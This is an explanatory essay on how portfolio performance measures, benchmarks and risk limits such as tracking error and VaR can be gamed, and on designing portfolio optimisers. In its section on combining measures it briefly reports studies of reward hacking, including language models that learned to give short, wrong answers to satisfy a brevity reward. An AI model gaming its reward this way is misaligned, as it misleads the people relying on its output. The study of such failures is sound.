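A fund that earns 2% above the risk-free rate in 99 years out of 100 and loses 80% in the other has an average excess return of 1.18% and a volatility of 8.2%, so its true Sharpe ratio is about 0.14. But the chance that a 20-year record contains no loss is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, and such a record has zero volatility and an infinite Sharpe ratio. One or more losses in the 20 years would make the average, and so the ratio, negative, which means that no 20-year record gives a ratio close to 0.14.

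Could a better measure help? The same four economists returned to the problem in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). They found that manipulation has a substantial effect on popular measures even when trading is expensive, and derived a measure that resists it:

Θ = 1 ÷ [(1 − ρ)Δt] × ln{(1 ÷ T) × Σ[(1 + rₜ) ÷ (1 + fₜ)]^(1 − ρ)}

- T is the number of periods in the record, and Δt is the length of each in years. The sum Σ runs over all the periods.
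- rₜ is the fund's return in period t, and fₜ is the risk-free rate.
- ρ (rho) is the investor's aversion to risk, for which they used values between 2 and 4.

Θ (theta) is the annual return above the risk-free rate that a riskless asset would have to pay to earn the same score as the fund. Rácz explains that the measure has to give a single score, not depend on the fund's size and be consistent with market equilibrium. It must also prevent managers without special information from improving their expected score by departing from the benchmark. The formula does this by penalising large losses more than proportionally and by treating each period separately, so that managers don't benefit from adjusting risk to their past record.

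The scores below are for the crash-prone fund and an index fund with a 4% premium and 15% volatility, assuming lognormal index returns.

| Measure | Crash-prone fund, true odds | Crash-prone fund, record without a crash | Index fund, true odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 0.14 | Infinite | 0.27 |
| Θ with ρ = 2 | −2.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Θ with ρ = 3 | −9.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Θ with ρ = 4 | −26.0% | 2.0% | −0.5% |

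With the true odds, Θ is negative for the crash-prone fund at every level of risk aversion. But if the crash is missing from the record, Θ ranks the fund above the index, just as the Sharpe ratio does. "Manipulation-proof" means a manager cannot expect to gain by reshaping returns when the odds are known. Θ calculated from past returns still leaves out losses that haven't happened yet.

A related statistic, the doubt ratio, can at least raise suspicion of manipulation. It is roughly one plus twice the ratio of the average excess return to its variance. The doubt ratio is about 4.6 for the index fund and about 400 for a fund that earns a 2% premium with 1% volatility. Rácz reports that Brown and colleagues found 34 hedge funds out of 1,710 with ratios above 150, and that other statistical tests also flagged 27 of them. A genuinely safe fund can also have a high ratio, so a high ratio is a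 reason to examine the holdings rather than proof of manipulation.

Foster and Young (2008), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, reach a similar conclusion about track records in general. They prove that unskilled managers can mimic skilled ones closely enough to earn comparable fees, and that delayed bonuses or penalties for poor results don't separate the two groups. Investors therefore need to know something about the strategy itself. This is easier with an algorithm than with a secretive hedge fund, because the algorithm's owner can inspect every position and test it in a simulated crash. *OrderGrad* (2026), a paper on training for outcomes other than the average, includes a simulated market in which one asset can suddenly lose 50% to 70%, and these crashes are more frequent after training than during it.

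### Low tracking error with high total risk

A fund can stay close to its index and still carry more total risk than it needs, as the previous section noted. Richard Roll showed why in *A Mean/Variance Analysis of Tracking Error* (1992). The fund's total variance has three parts:

index variance + tracking error² + 2 × covariance of the index with the active positions

The algorithm minimises tracking error for a chosen active return, so it ignores the covariance between the active return and the index's return. Roll found that the best active positions are then the same for every index, however inefficient. The covariance is positive whenever the index has a higher expected return than the least volatile portfolio of the available shares. It equals the tracking error times that difference in expected return, divided by the information ratio.

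Suppose an index has an expected return of 7% and volatility of 15%, and the least volatile portfolio has an expected return of 5% and volatility of 12%. The manager's information ratio is 0.5.

| Portfolio | Expected return | Tracking error | Total volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 7% | 0% | 15% |
| Lowest tracking error for a 2% active return | 9% | 4% | 16.5% |
| Lowest total volatility for the same return | 9% | 9% | 14.4% |
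| 4% tracking error, total volatility capped at 15% | 8.5% | 4% | 15% |

The manager who minimises tracking error takes on 16.5% volatility, although another portfolio offers the same expected return with 14.4%. The pension mandate's tracking error limit is meant to control risk, but it rules out the less volatile portfolio, whose tracking error is more than twice the limit. That portfolio has less total risk than the index and a higher expected return.

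Roll suggested also limiting the portfolio's sensitivity to the index, while Jorion proposed the cap on total volatility mentioned in the previous section. On a chart of expected return against variance, the portfolios with a given tracking error form a flat ellipse, so a manager can often reduce volatility substantially while giving up little return. In this example, the cap reduces volatility by 1.5 points and expected return by about 0.45 points, leaving just enough return to meet the trustees' 1.5% target. Total risk is still higher than it needs to be, because the fund has to stay near an inefficient index. *Reconciling Tracking Error Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Active Portfolio Management* (Lucchetti, Nicolau and colleagues, 2024) combines the tracking-error limit with a limit on VaR instead of total volatility.

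### Choosing an easy benchmark

Active return depends as much on the benchmark as on the portfolio. *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry* (Sensoy, 2009) compared the benchmarks that US equity funds named in their prospectuses with the company size and value or growth style of the shares they held. Almost one-third of the funds named a benchmark that didn't match. Investors still put more money into funds that beat the named benchmark, even after Sensoy controlled for measures that better reflected the fund's style. Sensoy concludes that this response is unlikely to be rational and that the pattern is consistent with funds choosing benchmarks to attract money. The problem seems to have eased somewhat, as a later study summarised by Alpha Architect (2024) found that the share of funds with mismatched benchmarks fell from 34.2% to 27.2% over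 the sample period.

Changing the benchmark after the results are known is harder to excuse than a mismatch, which could simply be careless. For *Moving the Goalposts*, Mullally and Rossi (2025) collected benchmark changes by hand from fund prospectuses. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance* (2022), 1,050 of 2,870 funds changed their benchmark at least once between 2006 and 2018. The indexes these funds added had lower past returns than their existing ones, by 0.83% over one year, 2.39% over five and 4.81% over ten. US rules let a fund compare its old returns with the new index and stop mentioning the old index after a year.

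New strategies, which can be a good reason to switch benchmarks, don't seem to explain the gap. It was even larger when Mullally and Rossi compared the added indexes with those that best matched the funds' actual strategies. Funds with high fees or poor past performance were also more likely to switch. Over the next five years, funds that changed benchmarks attracted $70 million more than funds that didn't, yet they continued to underperform their peers. Mullally and Rossi propose that funds compare each year's return only with the benchmark they named at the time.

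These studies are about people with fees to earn, so they don't show how often algorithms will do the same. An optimiser is usually given its benchmark and doesn't have to attract clients. But its developers may try several indexes in back-tests, and an automated research system could do so much faster. Suppose five indexes are equally suitable, and their average annual returns over three years vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. Choosing the index with the lowest return adds about 1.2 points a year to the measured active return, which is most of the pension fund's target. The benchmark should therefore be fixed before testing and stored where the algorithm can't change it.

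An algorithm can also exploit a poor benchmark that it didn't choose. *Credit Where It's Not Due*, a study of active US bond funds, found that the funds beat their declared benchmarks by 3% over 36 months but lagged more suitable ones. The funds tended to carry more systematic (market-wide) risk than their declared benchmarks. An optimiser can do the same with shares. If the index has a 4% premium and 15% volatility, a fund with 10% more market exposure than the index has an expected active return of 0.4% and a tracking error of 1.5%. This gives it an information ratio of 0.27 without any skill at choosing shares.

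### Whether several measures are better than one

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) argues for combining measures because several independent examiners are harder to deceive than one. Averaging the measures also reduces error if their errors are independent, although one measure prone to extreme errors can still distort the average.

Performance measures are rarely independent of one another. Goetzmann and colleagues show that the options strategy that maximises the Sharpe ratio also maximises M-squared, which restates the ratio as a return, and that the information ratio can be manipulated in the same way. In the 20-year record without a crash, the crash-prone fund also has no volatility and no drawdown, so a weighted average of these measures would rate it highly whatever the weights.

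An extra measure is more useful when it covers something the others leave out, as total volatility does for tracking error. The theorem still applies to whatever remains outside the objective. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) derives a similar result for AI agents whose evaluation covers only some aspects of quality. The designer must also choose weights, but a wrong weight may do much less damage than an omission. In the four-score example, the best fund has a total of 20. An objective that includes all four scores but gives the first two twice their proper weight leads to a total of 19.0, compared with 14.1 for an objective that omits the other two.

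That example assumes that each further gain in a score is harder to achieve than the last. Weights can matter far more when one measure is much easier to improve than another. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for both correctness and brevity. The models often learned to give short, wrong answers, and reducing the weight on brevity only delayed this. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked much better. A fund could apply the same idea by considering a strategy's Sharpe ratio only after the strategy has survived a simulated crash.

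## Should a model learn to forecast returns or to choose the portfolio directly?

The objective for the pension mandate, a′x − λx′Σx, requires forecasts of active returns, a. In a two-stage design, a machine-learning model produces these forecasts and an optimiser uses them to choose a portfolio. Training reduces the model's forecast error on past data, usually measured as the average squared difference between forecast and actual returns. The trustees' risk limit, the tobacco ban and trading costs enter only at the second stage.

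A direct design trains the model on the investment objective. The model takes in facts about each company, such as its size and recent return, and outputs portfolio weights. A program then calculates what those weights would have earned in each past month, scores the results with the client's objective and adjusts the model to raise the score. The process may not include a return forecast.

If models learned perfectly, the choice would hardly matter for a mean-variance objective. The optimiser uses only the covariances and each share's expected return, and a perfect model trained to minimise average squared error would forecast exactly that expected return. The dispute is about models that learn imperfectly from short, noisy records.

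### When the better forecast gives the worse portfolio

Suppose share A will return 5% and share B 4%, and a fund buys whichever has the higher forecast.

| | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Sum of squared errors | Share bought | Fund's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.72 | B | 4% |
| Model 2 | 9% | 6% | 20 | A | 5% |

Model 1 has a much smaller forecast error but leads to the wrong share. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) propose judging a forecast by its decision error, which is how much worse the resulting decision is than the best possible one. The decision error is one percentage point for Model 1 and zero for Model 2.

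The ranking depends on the mandate, however. Suppose the manager instead overweights one share and underweights the other by the same amount, and a risk penalty determines the size of the position. Model 2 forecasts a gap of three points when the true gap is one, so the position is three times too large and the fund scores minus three times the best attainable score. Model 1 leads to a small position in the wrong direction and scores minus 0.44 times the best, so it is now the better model. If a hard cap limits the position to its ideal size, Model 2 achieves the best score again. A measure of forecast error that ignores the client's limits cannot rank the models correctly in all these cases.

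Decision error is hard to train on because training proceeds by small adjustments that each improve the score. Raising Model 1's forecast for A from 4.4% to 4.5% leaves the error unchanged, while raising it to 4.7% removes the error entirely. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derive a substitute, called the SPO+ loss, that responds to small adjustments. They prove that minimising it also minimises the decision error if the distribution of the unknown returns is fully known, continuous and symmetric around its mean. The returns of a fund that sells insurance against crashes are far from symmetric. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Grigas, 2021) extends the theory to limited data and reports experiments on portfolio allocation.

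In the original experiments on finding the shortest route through a network, the advantage grew as the true relationship departed further from the form the model assumed. When the relationship was highly nonlinear, a linear model trained on the substitute beat a random forest, a more flexible method that averages many decision trees, because the linear model's errors did less damage to the choice of route.

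### How an optimiser amplifies errors

Richard Michaud called optimisers "estimation-error maximizers" in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (1989). An optimiser gives the most weight to shares with high forecast returns relative to their risk, and these tend to be the ones whose forecasts are too high. Smith and Winkler named the general effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Suppose the true active returns of a large group of shares vary with a standard deviation of 1%, and the forecasts add independent errors with a standard deviation of 2%. The errors average zero across the group, but the tenth of the shares with the highest forecasts have an average forecast of 3.9% and an average true active return of only 0.8%. Multiplying every forecast by 1² ÷ (1² + 2²), or 0.2, corrects this by shrinking the forecasts towards the average. A model trained to minimise squared error should learn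 to do this by itself, because shrunken forecasts have smaller errors. Historical average returns aren't shrunk in this way, and a model that has fitted the noise in its training data doesn't shrink its forecasts enough.

Forecast errors do more damage when assets are close substitutes. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give an extreme example of two assets with a correlation of 0.99, each with an expected return of 8% and volatility of 20%. The ideal portfolio holds half of each. If the manager estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the optimiser puts 635% of the portfolio into it and −535% into the other. This portfolio's forecast return is 14.4%, but its true expected return is still 8% and its volatility has risen to 26%.

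The same mechanism can produce the inflated information ratios that made the penalty-only portfolio dangerous earlier. If the manager uses historical averages as forecasts and knows the covariances exactly, then roughly:

believed ratio² = true ratio² + (number of free weights ÷ years of history)

With 25 shares, 24 of the active weights are free, because all 25 must sum to zero. If the best attainable information ratio is 0.5 and the manager has ten years of data, the manager will believe the portfolio's ratio is √(0.25 + 2.4), or about 1.6, when it is actually about 0.15. With λ at 8.3, the penalty alone would allow tracking error of nearly 10%, while the mandate's limit is 4%. Daily data would not make the estimates of average returns more precise, because their precision depends on how many years the record covers. It would improve the estimates of covariances, though risk models still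 miss some risks.

### Equal weighting as a baseline

The simplest way to avoid forecast errors is to make no forecasts, for example by putting an equal share of the money into each asset. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared this rule with 14 optimisation models, including the basic mean-variance portfolio and many extensions designed to cope with estimation error. Across seven datasets, none of the models was consistently better than equal weighting on the Sharpe ratio, turnover or the certainty-equivalent return, which is the guaranteed return that an investor would find as attractive as the portfolio's uncertain return.

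They also calculated how much history the basic model needs before it can be expected to beat equal weighting. With data resembling the US stock market, it needs around 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Managers typically use five or ten years. The 2006 draft attributes much more of the poor performance to errors in expected returns than to errors in covariances. The portfolio with the best Sharpe ratio in that draft ignores expected returns, minimises variance and bans short positions, but it did not beat equal weighting by a statistically significant margin in any dataset.

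Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, explain the result. For many assets and a long record, they show that an optimised portfolio based on historical estimates reaches this fraction of the best possible Sharpe ratio:

√[(1 − η) ÷ (1 + η ÷ SR²)]

Here η (eta) is the number of assets divided by the number of months of data, and SR is the best possible monthly Sharpe ratio. Suppose the best possible ratio is 0.5 a year, or 0.144 a month. With 25 assets and ten years of data, the optimised portfolio achieves about 27% of that ratio. If equal weighting achieves 85%, which Yuan and Zhou consider quite possible, the optimiser needs 3,205 months of data to match it. They also prove that equal weighting approaches the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows, provided that a single factor drives all returns and the remaining risks diversify away.

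These figures apply to optimisers that estimate each asset's return from its own past. A model can instead learn one rule for all shares, such as how a company's valuation relates to its next return. Each month then provides over a thousand observations for estimating that rule, instead of one for each share's separate estimate. DeMiguel and colleagues suggested this approach as promising. Equal weighting remains a useful benchmark for any such model. For the pension fund, a second benchmark is the index without its tobacco shares, which needs no return forecasts and has low tracking error.

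### The evidence for direct training

In *Deep Parametric Portfolio Policies*, Simon, Weibels and Zimmermann (2026) trained a neural network to maximise an investor's utility. The network starts from equal weights and adjusts them according to 157 characteristics of each company. The data covered shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange from 1971 to 2020. They trained the network on the first 20 years, chose settings on the next five and tested it on the following year, then repeated the process a year later. No holding could exceed 3% of the portfolio, and short positions could total at most 100% of its value.

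The utility function has a risk-aversion setting, γ, and higher values penalise bad months more heavily. The test results below are before trading costs.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Worst month | Monthly trading, as a share of the portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 0.65 | −26% | 8% |
| Weighting by company size | 0.66 | −24% | 7% |
| Forecast returns first | 1.00 | −35% | 186% |
| Network trained on the Sharpe ratio | 1.88 | −13% | 188% |
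| Network trained on utility, γ = 5 | 1.92 | −18% | 256% |
| Network trained on utility, γ = 20 | 2.05 | −14% | 173% |

The model trained to choose the portfolio directly had nearly twice the Sharpe ratio of the forecasting model. But the forecasting model seems to have had no risk measure in its objective, and much of the gap may therefore come from considering risk at all rather than from considering it during training. A fairer comparison would have passed the same forecasts to an optimiser with a risk model and trading costs.

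The network beat a linear policy with the same objective by 1.02 percentage points of certainty-equivalent return a month at γ = 2, but by 0.46 points at γ = 20. Simon and colleagues explain that errors in a model's parameters make portfolio returns more variable, so a risk-averse objective penalizes complex policies. In a simplified version, they show that the effective number of parameters is the actual number divided by γ. A cautious client therefore has less to gain from a complex model.

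Including trading costs in the objective further reduced the network's lead over the linear policy, to between 0.10 and 0.39 points a month, and the lead was statistically significant at the 5% level only for γ = 2. Without short positions, which many pension mandates forbid, the network's Sharpe ratio was between 1.04 and 1.23 before costs, still well above that of equal weighting.

Trading costs are another reason to train a model to choose the portfolio directly. Suppose buying and later selling a share costs 1%. Shares picked by one signal will gain 1% next month and nothing afterwards, while shares picked by another will gain 0.3% a month for a year. A model that minimises the error in next month's forecast relies mainly on the first signal, even though it earns nothing after costs and the second earns 2.6% over the year. Malamud, Jensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Machine learning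 and the implementable efficient frontier* that models trained to forecast returns rely too much on short-lived characteristics of small companies in this way. Their model learns portfolio weights from an objective that includes trading costs, and achieves higher net returns at each level of risk.

*AlphaPortfolio* (Cong, Tang and Wang, 2026) uses reinforcement learning and a neural network that compares shares with one another. The method can pursue goals that are not a sum of monthly results, which could include the chance of meeting the pension trustees' three-year target. A 2021 version by Cong, Tang and colleagues reported a Sharpe ratio above two in tests on new data, and an annual return more than 13 percentage points above what common risk factors explain. The 2026 version attributes the gains partly to choosing the portfolio directly and partly to how the network handles sequences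 and links between shares, so the results don't isolate the effect of the objective.

The gains are smaller in some other markets. In *End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing*, Pollok and Robik (2026) found that their better directly trained model matched or beat equal weighting only when trading costs were low or moderate.

### Does training on the client's objective always help?

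The case for direct training assumes that a model trained on the client's objective will do better on that objective. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that this assumption failed in both tasks they tested, diagnosing conditions from chest X-rays and classifying small photographs from the CIFAR datasets.

In the main X-ray experiment, missing a case of pneumonia counted 99 times as much as a false alarm. Autor and colleagues trained one network with these weights and another without them, then used a formula to adjust the second network's probabilities for the weights. The second network did 7% better on the weighted error, on average over five runs. The improvement was 27% when they gave the extra weight to cats in the photographs, but only 1.4% for infiltration, another finding on X-rays. Final classifications improved less, by 5.8% for pneumonia and not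 at all for two other conditions.

They explain this by separating learning from choosing. The weights correctly make a network raise the alarm when the diagnosis is uncertain, but they also reduce the reward for learning to make it more certain. If an X-ray has a 10% chance of showing pneumonia, the weighted network's best output is 92%. At a 50% chance, it is 99%. Learning to tell these two patients apart barely changes the output, so training does little to encourage it.

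Autor and colleagues limit their claims to classification and exclude sequential decisions, but something similar can happen with portfolios. Under the utility function that Simon and colleagues use, a month's influence on training is proportional to (1 + r)^(−γ), where r is the portfolio's return. A month with a 20% loss therefore counts 1.6 times as much as a flat month at γ = 2, but 87 times as much at γ = 20, so at the higher value a handful of crashes could dominate what the model learns.

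The problem should be milder for the pension manager, whose objective concerns active returns. On the same scale, the penalty of 8.3 corresponds to γ of about 17, so a month in which the fund trails its index by 3% would count only 1.7 times as much as an average one. With tracking error of 3% a year, the fund will rarely have such a month.

The portfolio evidence is mixed. The networks trained on utility at γ = 10 and γ = 20 had higher Sharpe ratios than the network trained on the Sharpe ratio itself, although the gap is small enough to be luck. But Simon and colleagues found that a network trained for a given level of risk aversion worked better for that investor than networks trained for other levels. This suggests the weight on bad months did no serious harm.

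Adjusting afterwards is also harder with portfolios. For an X-ray, a short formula converts accurate probabilities into the right decision. For 500 shares, an optimiser needs 500 expected returns, 500 volatilities, 124,750 correlations and trading costs that depend on current holdings. Errors in these inputs can undo the benefit of learning without the client's weights.

For the pension fund, the two-stage design still looks like the better starting point, with shrunken forecasts and the penalty and hard cap from earlier. People can inspect the forecasts and question an implausible one. If the trustees change the cap or ban another industry, the manager can rerun the optimiser without retraining the model. One forecasting model can also serve many clients. Direct designs are becoming easier to inspect, however. *AlphaGlass* (Bell, Kakhbod and colleagues, 2026) describes one that traces each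 weight to particular company characteristics. The case for direct training is strongest where trading costs are high or the goal doesn't split into separate periods.

### Choosing among many back-tests

With either design, researchers usually try many versions and keep the one with the best backtest. Luck inflates that version's record, as with the 100 unskilled strategies described earlier. Over five years, the best of 10 unrelated versions with no skill will typically show a Sharpe ratio of about 0.7, the best of 100 about 1.1 and the best of 1,000 about 1.4. Trying more versions improves the best backtest but not the chosen version's future returns, a problem researchers call backtest overfitting.

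Testing on later data, as Simon and colleagues did, removes much but not all of the problem. Their 157 characteristics come from published research, some of which used data from the same years as their tests. An investor in 1996 could not have known which characteristics academics would later find profitable. Language models can also introduce hindsight if their training text covers the test period.

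Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) measured the effect in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*. They compared the back-tests of 888 trading algorithms, written by users of the online platform Quantopian, with at least six months of later results. The Sharpe ratio in the back-test explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more back-tests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of the back-test. Volatility and the worst drawdown were more informative, and a machine-learning model that combined many features of the back-tests explained 17%.

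The 2.5% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because six months is too short to reveal skill. Over that period, luck alone gives an annualised Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4. Even if the algorithms' true ratios varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1, they would explain only about a third of the variance in six-month results. The link between more back-testing and larger shortfalls in later performance is better evidence of overfitting.

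Bailey and López de Prado (2014) proposed a correction in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*. It asks how confident one can be that the winner beats the best result that luck would produce:

Φ{(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √[1 − skew × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²]}

- SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, and T is the number of periods.
- SR₀ is the highest ratio to expect from luck alone. It rises with the number of versions tried and with how widely their Sharpe ratios vary.
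- Skew measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis how often extreme returns occur. For a bell curve they are 0 and 3.
- Φ (phi) turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of monthly returns that follow a bell curve. If it was the only version tested, the confidence that its Sharpe ratio beats zero is 99.9%. If it was the best of 100 unrelated versions, SR₀ is about 1.1 a year and the confidence falls to 78%. The confidence falls further, to 74%, if the returns have a skew of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, which are typical signs of occasional large losses.

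*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2017) describes another check. Researchers divide the record into blocks, pick the version that performs best in half of them, and see how it ranks in the other half. They repeat this for every possible split. If the chosen version often ranks in the bottom half, the selection process is mostly picking versions that were lucky.

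Both corrections need a record of every version tried, including the abandoned ones. People rarely keep one, but a firm that automates its research can log each trial as it runs. Related versions complicate the count, because 100 small variations on one idea are less likely to produce a good result by luck than 100 separate ideas.

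## How is a risk budget written, and how can it be met without limiting the risk that matters?

The pension mandate caps tracking error at 4% but doesn't specify which positions may use it. To turn the cap into a risk budget, the manager has to split the portfolio's risk into parts, which is awkward because the volatilities of the parts don't sum to the volatility of the portfolio.

### Dividing total risk

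Consider a portfolio with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds. Shares have a volatility of 16% and bonds 6%, and their correlation is 0.1. The share holding alone would give the portfolio a volatility of 9.6% and the bond holding alone 2.4%. Together they give 10.1%, less than the sum of 12%, because the two often move in different directions.

The usual solution is to look at how each asset moves with the whole portfolio. The risk contribution of asset i is

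RCᵢ = xᵢ × (Σx)ᵢ ÷ σ

- xᵢ is the asset's weight. For total risk this is its weight in the portfolio, and for tracking error its active weight.
- (Σx)ᵢ is the covariance of the asset's return with the portfolio's return.
- σ is the portfolio's volatility, or its tracking error if the weights are active.

The weighted covariances sum to the portfolio's covariance with itself, which is σ². Dividing by σ gives σ, so the contributions always add up to total risk.

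| | Share of the money | Volatility alone | Risk contribution | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 60% | 9.6% | 9.3 points | 92% |
| Bonds | 40% | 2.4% | 0.8 points | 8% |
| Portfolio | 100% | | 10.1% | 100% |

Shares supply about 92% of this portfolio's variance, which may surprise a client who thinks of it as balanced. However, the risk contributions describe the effect of small changes in holdings. Replacing all the bonds with cash would reduce volatility by 0.5 points, not the 0.8 points that the bonds contribute.

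One response is to give every asset the same risk contribution. With two assets, this means weights in inverse proportion to volatility, here 27% in shares and 73% in bonds. With more assets, an optimiser can find the weights by minimising

½x′Σx − Σᵢ bᵢ ln xᵢ

where bᵢ is the share of risk budgeted to asset i. At the minimum, xᵢ × (Σx)ᵢ equals bᵢ for every asset, and the manager then rescales the weights to sum to one. Equal values of b give equal risk contributions, and unequal values give any other budget.

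This method needs no return forecasts, so it avoids the errors described in the previous section, but it relies heavily on the risk estimates. The equal-risk portfolio has a volatility of only 6.5%. To match the 60/40 portfolio's 10.1%, the fund would have to borrow €56 for every €100 it owns. If the correlation then rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the equal-risk portfolio with borrowing would have a volatility of 12.2%, against 11.2% for the 60/40 portfolio.

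A manager can also budget risk by strategy. Suppose the pension manager's company selection has an information ratio of 0.4, its country selection has a ratio of 0.3, and the two strategies are independent. The best split gives each strategy a tracking error proportional to its information ratio.

| Strategy | Information ratio | Tracking error alone | Risk contribution | Expected active return |
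|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing companies | 0.4 | 2.4% | 1.92 points | 0.96% |
| Choosing countries | 0.3 | 1.8% | 1.08 points | 0.54% |
| Both | 0.5 | 3.0% | 3.00% | 1.50% |

Each strategy contributes the same share of the total risk as of the expected return, 64% for one and 36% for the other. If these shares differed, the manager could gain by moving risk from one strategy to the other. The budget leaves room for error, since total tracking error reaches the 4% limit only if the correlation between the strategies rises to about 0.8. The next section covers the further problems that arise when a budget is split among separate managers.

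### The Norwegian fund's limits

The Government Pension Fund Global invests Norway's oil revenues and was worth almost 21,300 billion kroner at the end of 2025. The Ministry of Finance sets its benchmark and mandate, and the central bank, Norges Bank, manages it through a unit called NBIM. The main limit is 1.25 percentage points of "expected relative volatility", the fund's name for forecast tracking error. NBIM's *Risk management* lists many others, including these:

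| Limit | Set by | Level | In use at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast tracking error | Ministry | At most 1.25 points | 0.4 |
| Expected shortfall against the benchmark | Norges Bank's board | At most 3.75 points | 1.0 |
| Overlap of shares with the benchmark | Norges Bank's board | At least 60% | 87% |
| Borrowing, as a share of equity and fixed-income investments | Norges Bank's board | At most 5% | 0.1% |
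| Options sold, as a share of the fund | Norges Bank's board | At most 2.5% | 0% |
| Unlisted property, as a share of the fund | Ministry | At most 7% | 1.8% |

The fund once relied much more on a single number, its tracking-error limit. The limit was 1.5 percentage points in 2008, when the fund trailed its benchmark by 3.37 points, according to NBIM's *2008 annual report*. If active returns followed a bell curve around zero, a fund using the whole limit would trail by at least that much in only about one year in 80.

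*The management of the Government Pension Fund*, a 2010 white paper from the Norwegian Ministry of Finance, explained why the limit had given so little warning. Like the crash-prone fund described earlier, some active strategies do well for years before a heavy loss, and tracking error is slow to reveal that risk. The white paper also observed that this shortfall hurt confidence in the management more than the benchmark's loss of 19.9%, because nobody had explained the risk beforehand. The Ministry lowered the limit to 1 point, restricted borrowing and told Norges Bank to add limits on risks that tracking error captures poorly.

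The limit on extreme losses came later. In Norges Bank's *Government Pension Fund Global* (2015), a letter to the Ministry, the bank argued that no single measure can capture all relevant risks over time. It chose expected shortfall over VaR because expected shortfall includes every loss in the tail. It also chose a different calculation method so that the new limit would not repeat the old one. The tracking-error model assumed a bell curve and used three years of data, while the new measure applies a longer price history, including 2008 and 2009, to the current portfolio. In 2016 the Ministry raised the tracking-error limit to 1.25 percentage points, as the pensions magazine IPE reports. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Annual white paper on the Government Pension Fund* (2026) leaves that limit unchanged.

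The expected-shortfall limit is fairly loose. In a letter from late 2025, Norges Bank put the average shortfall in the worst 2.5% of cases at 1.11 percentage points and tracking error at 0.41 percentage points. If the fund enlarged all its active positions in proportion, it would reach the tracking-error limit first. A portfolio would reach the shortfall limit first only if its expected shortfall were more than three times its tracking error, and under a normal distribution the ratio is 2.3. The shortfall limit would therefore constrain a large exposure to rare disasters, which was roughly the problem in 2008, but not a moderate one.

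### Moving losses beyond the VaR cut-off

VaR measures the loss at a cut-off probability but not how large the losses beyond it are. Imagine 100 equally likely months. In ten of them a fund loses €8 million, and in the rest it loses nothing, so its 95% VaR is €8 million. The mandate limits VaR to €6 million. The manager buys protection against six of the bad months and pays for it by selling protection in the other four, where the fund now loses €20 million. The average loss hasn't changed, but the probability of a loss has fallen to 4%, so VaR is zero. The fund now complies with its limit even though its worst loss is two and a half times as large.

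VaR can also discourage diversification. Suppose, ignoring interest, that two bonds each have an independent 4% chance of defaulting, and that a default wipes out the investment. An investor with €200 can put it all into one bond or €100 into each.

| | Chance of losing €200 | Chance of losing €100 | 95% VaR | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 4% | 0% | €0 | €160 |
| Two bonds | 0.16% | 7.68% | €100 | €103 |

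With one bond, the chance of a loss is 4%, which is below 5%, so VaR is zero. With two, the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, and VaR rises to €100. An optimiser that minimises VaR will put everything into one bond, making a total loss 25 times as likely as with two.

*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) models an investor under a value-at-risk (VaR) limit who maximises expected utility, trades continuously and must keep wealth above a floor with a stated probability. Protection against the worst markets costs the most, so the investor goes without it and holds wealth at the floor in moderately bad markets. Paying for that protection leaves the investor with less in the worst markets than without the limit. Basak and Shapiro found that investors with a VaR limit often hold more in risky assets than investors without one, and lose more when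 losses occur.

Their reasoning can be applied to an investor with logarithmic utility and a one-year horizon, in a market with a 4% premium, 15% volatility and an interest rate of zero. Without a limit, this fairly risk-tolerant investor has a 95% VaR of 33% and an average loss of 40% in the worst 5% of cases. Capping VaR at 10% raises the average loss in the worst 5% of cases to about 43%. Under the cap, the investor loses either at most 10% or at least 36%.

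Later models weaken the conclusion somewhat. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, let prices jump and found that this pushes the investor towards insuring the portfolio, which reduces the problem. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, found that investors with VaR limits tend to stabilise the market as a whole, although in some cases they make extreme losses more likely. Basak and Shapiro, by contrast, had found that such investors amplify volatility when markets fall. These results all come from theoretical models of what an efficient optimiser would do with a VaR limit, and an algorithm is probably closer to that than a human manager is.

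### What expected shortfall repairs and leaves open

Expected shortfall works in both examples. In the 100-month example, it rises from €8 million to €16 million when the manager moves the losses into the tail, and it correctly ranks two bonds as safer than one. The expected shortfall of two combined portfolios is never greater than the sum of their separate expected shortfalls. A limit on expected shortfall is also easy to use in an optimiser, because with a list of scenarios it can be written as a set of linear constraints.

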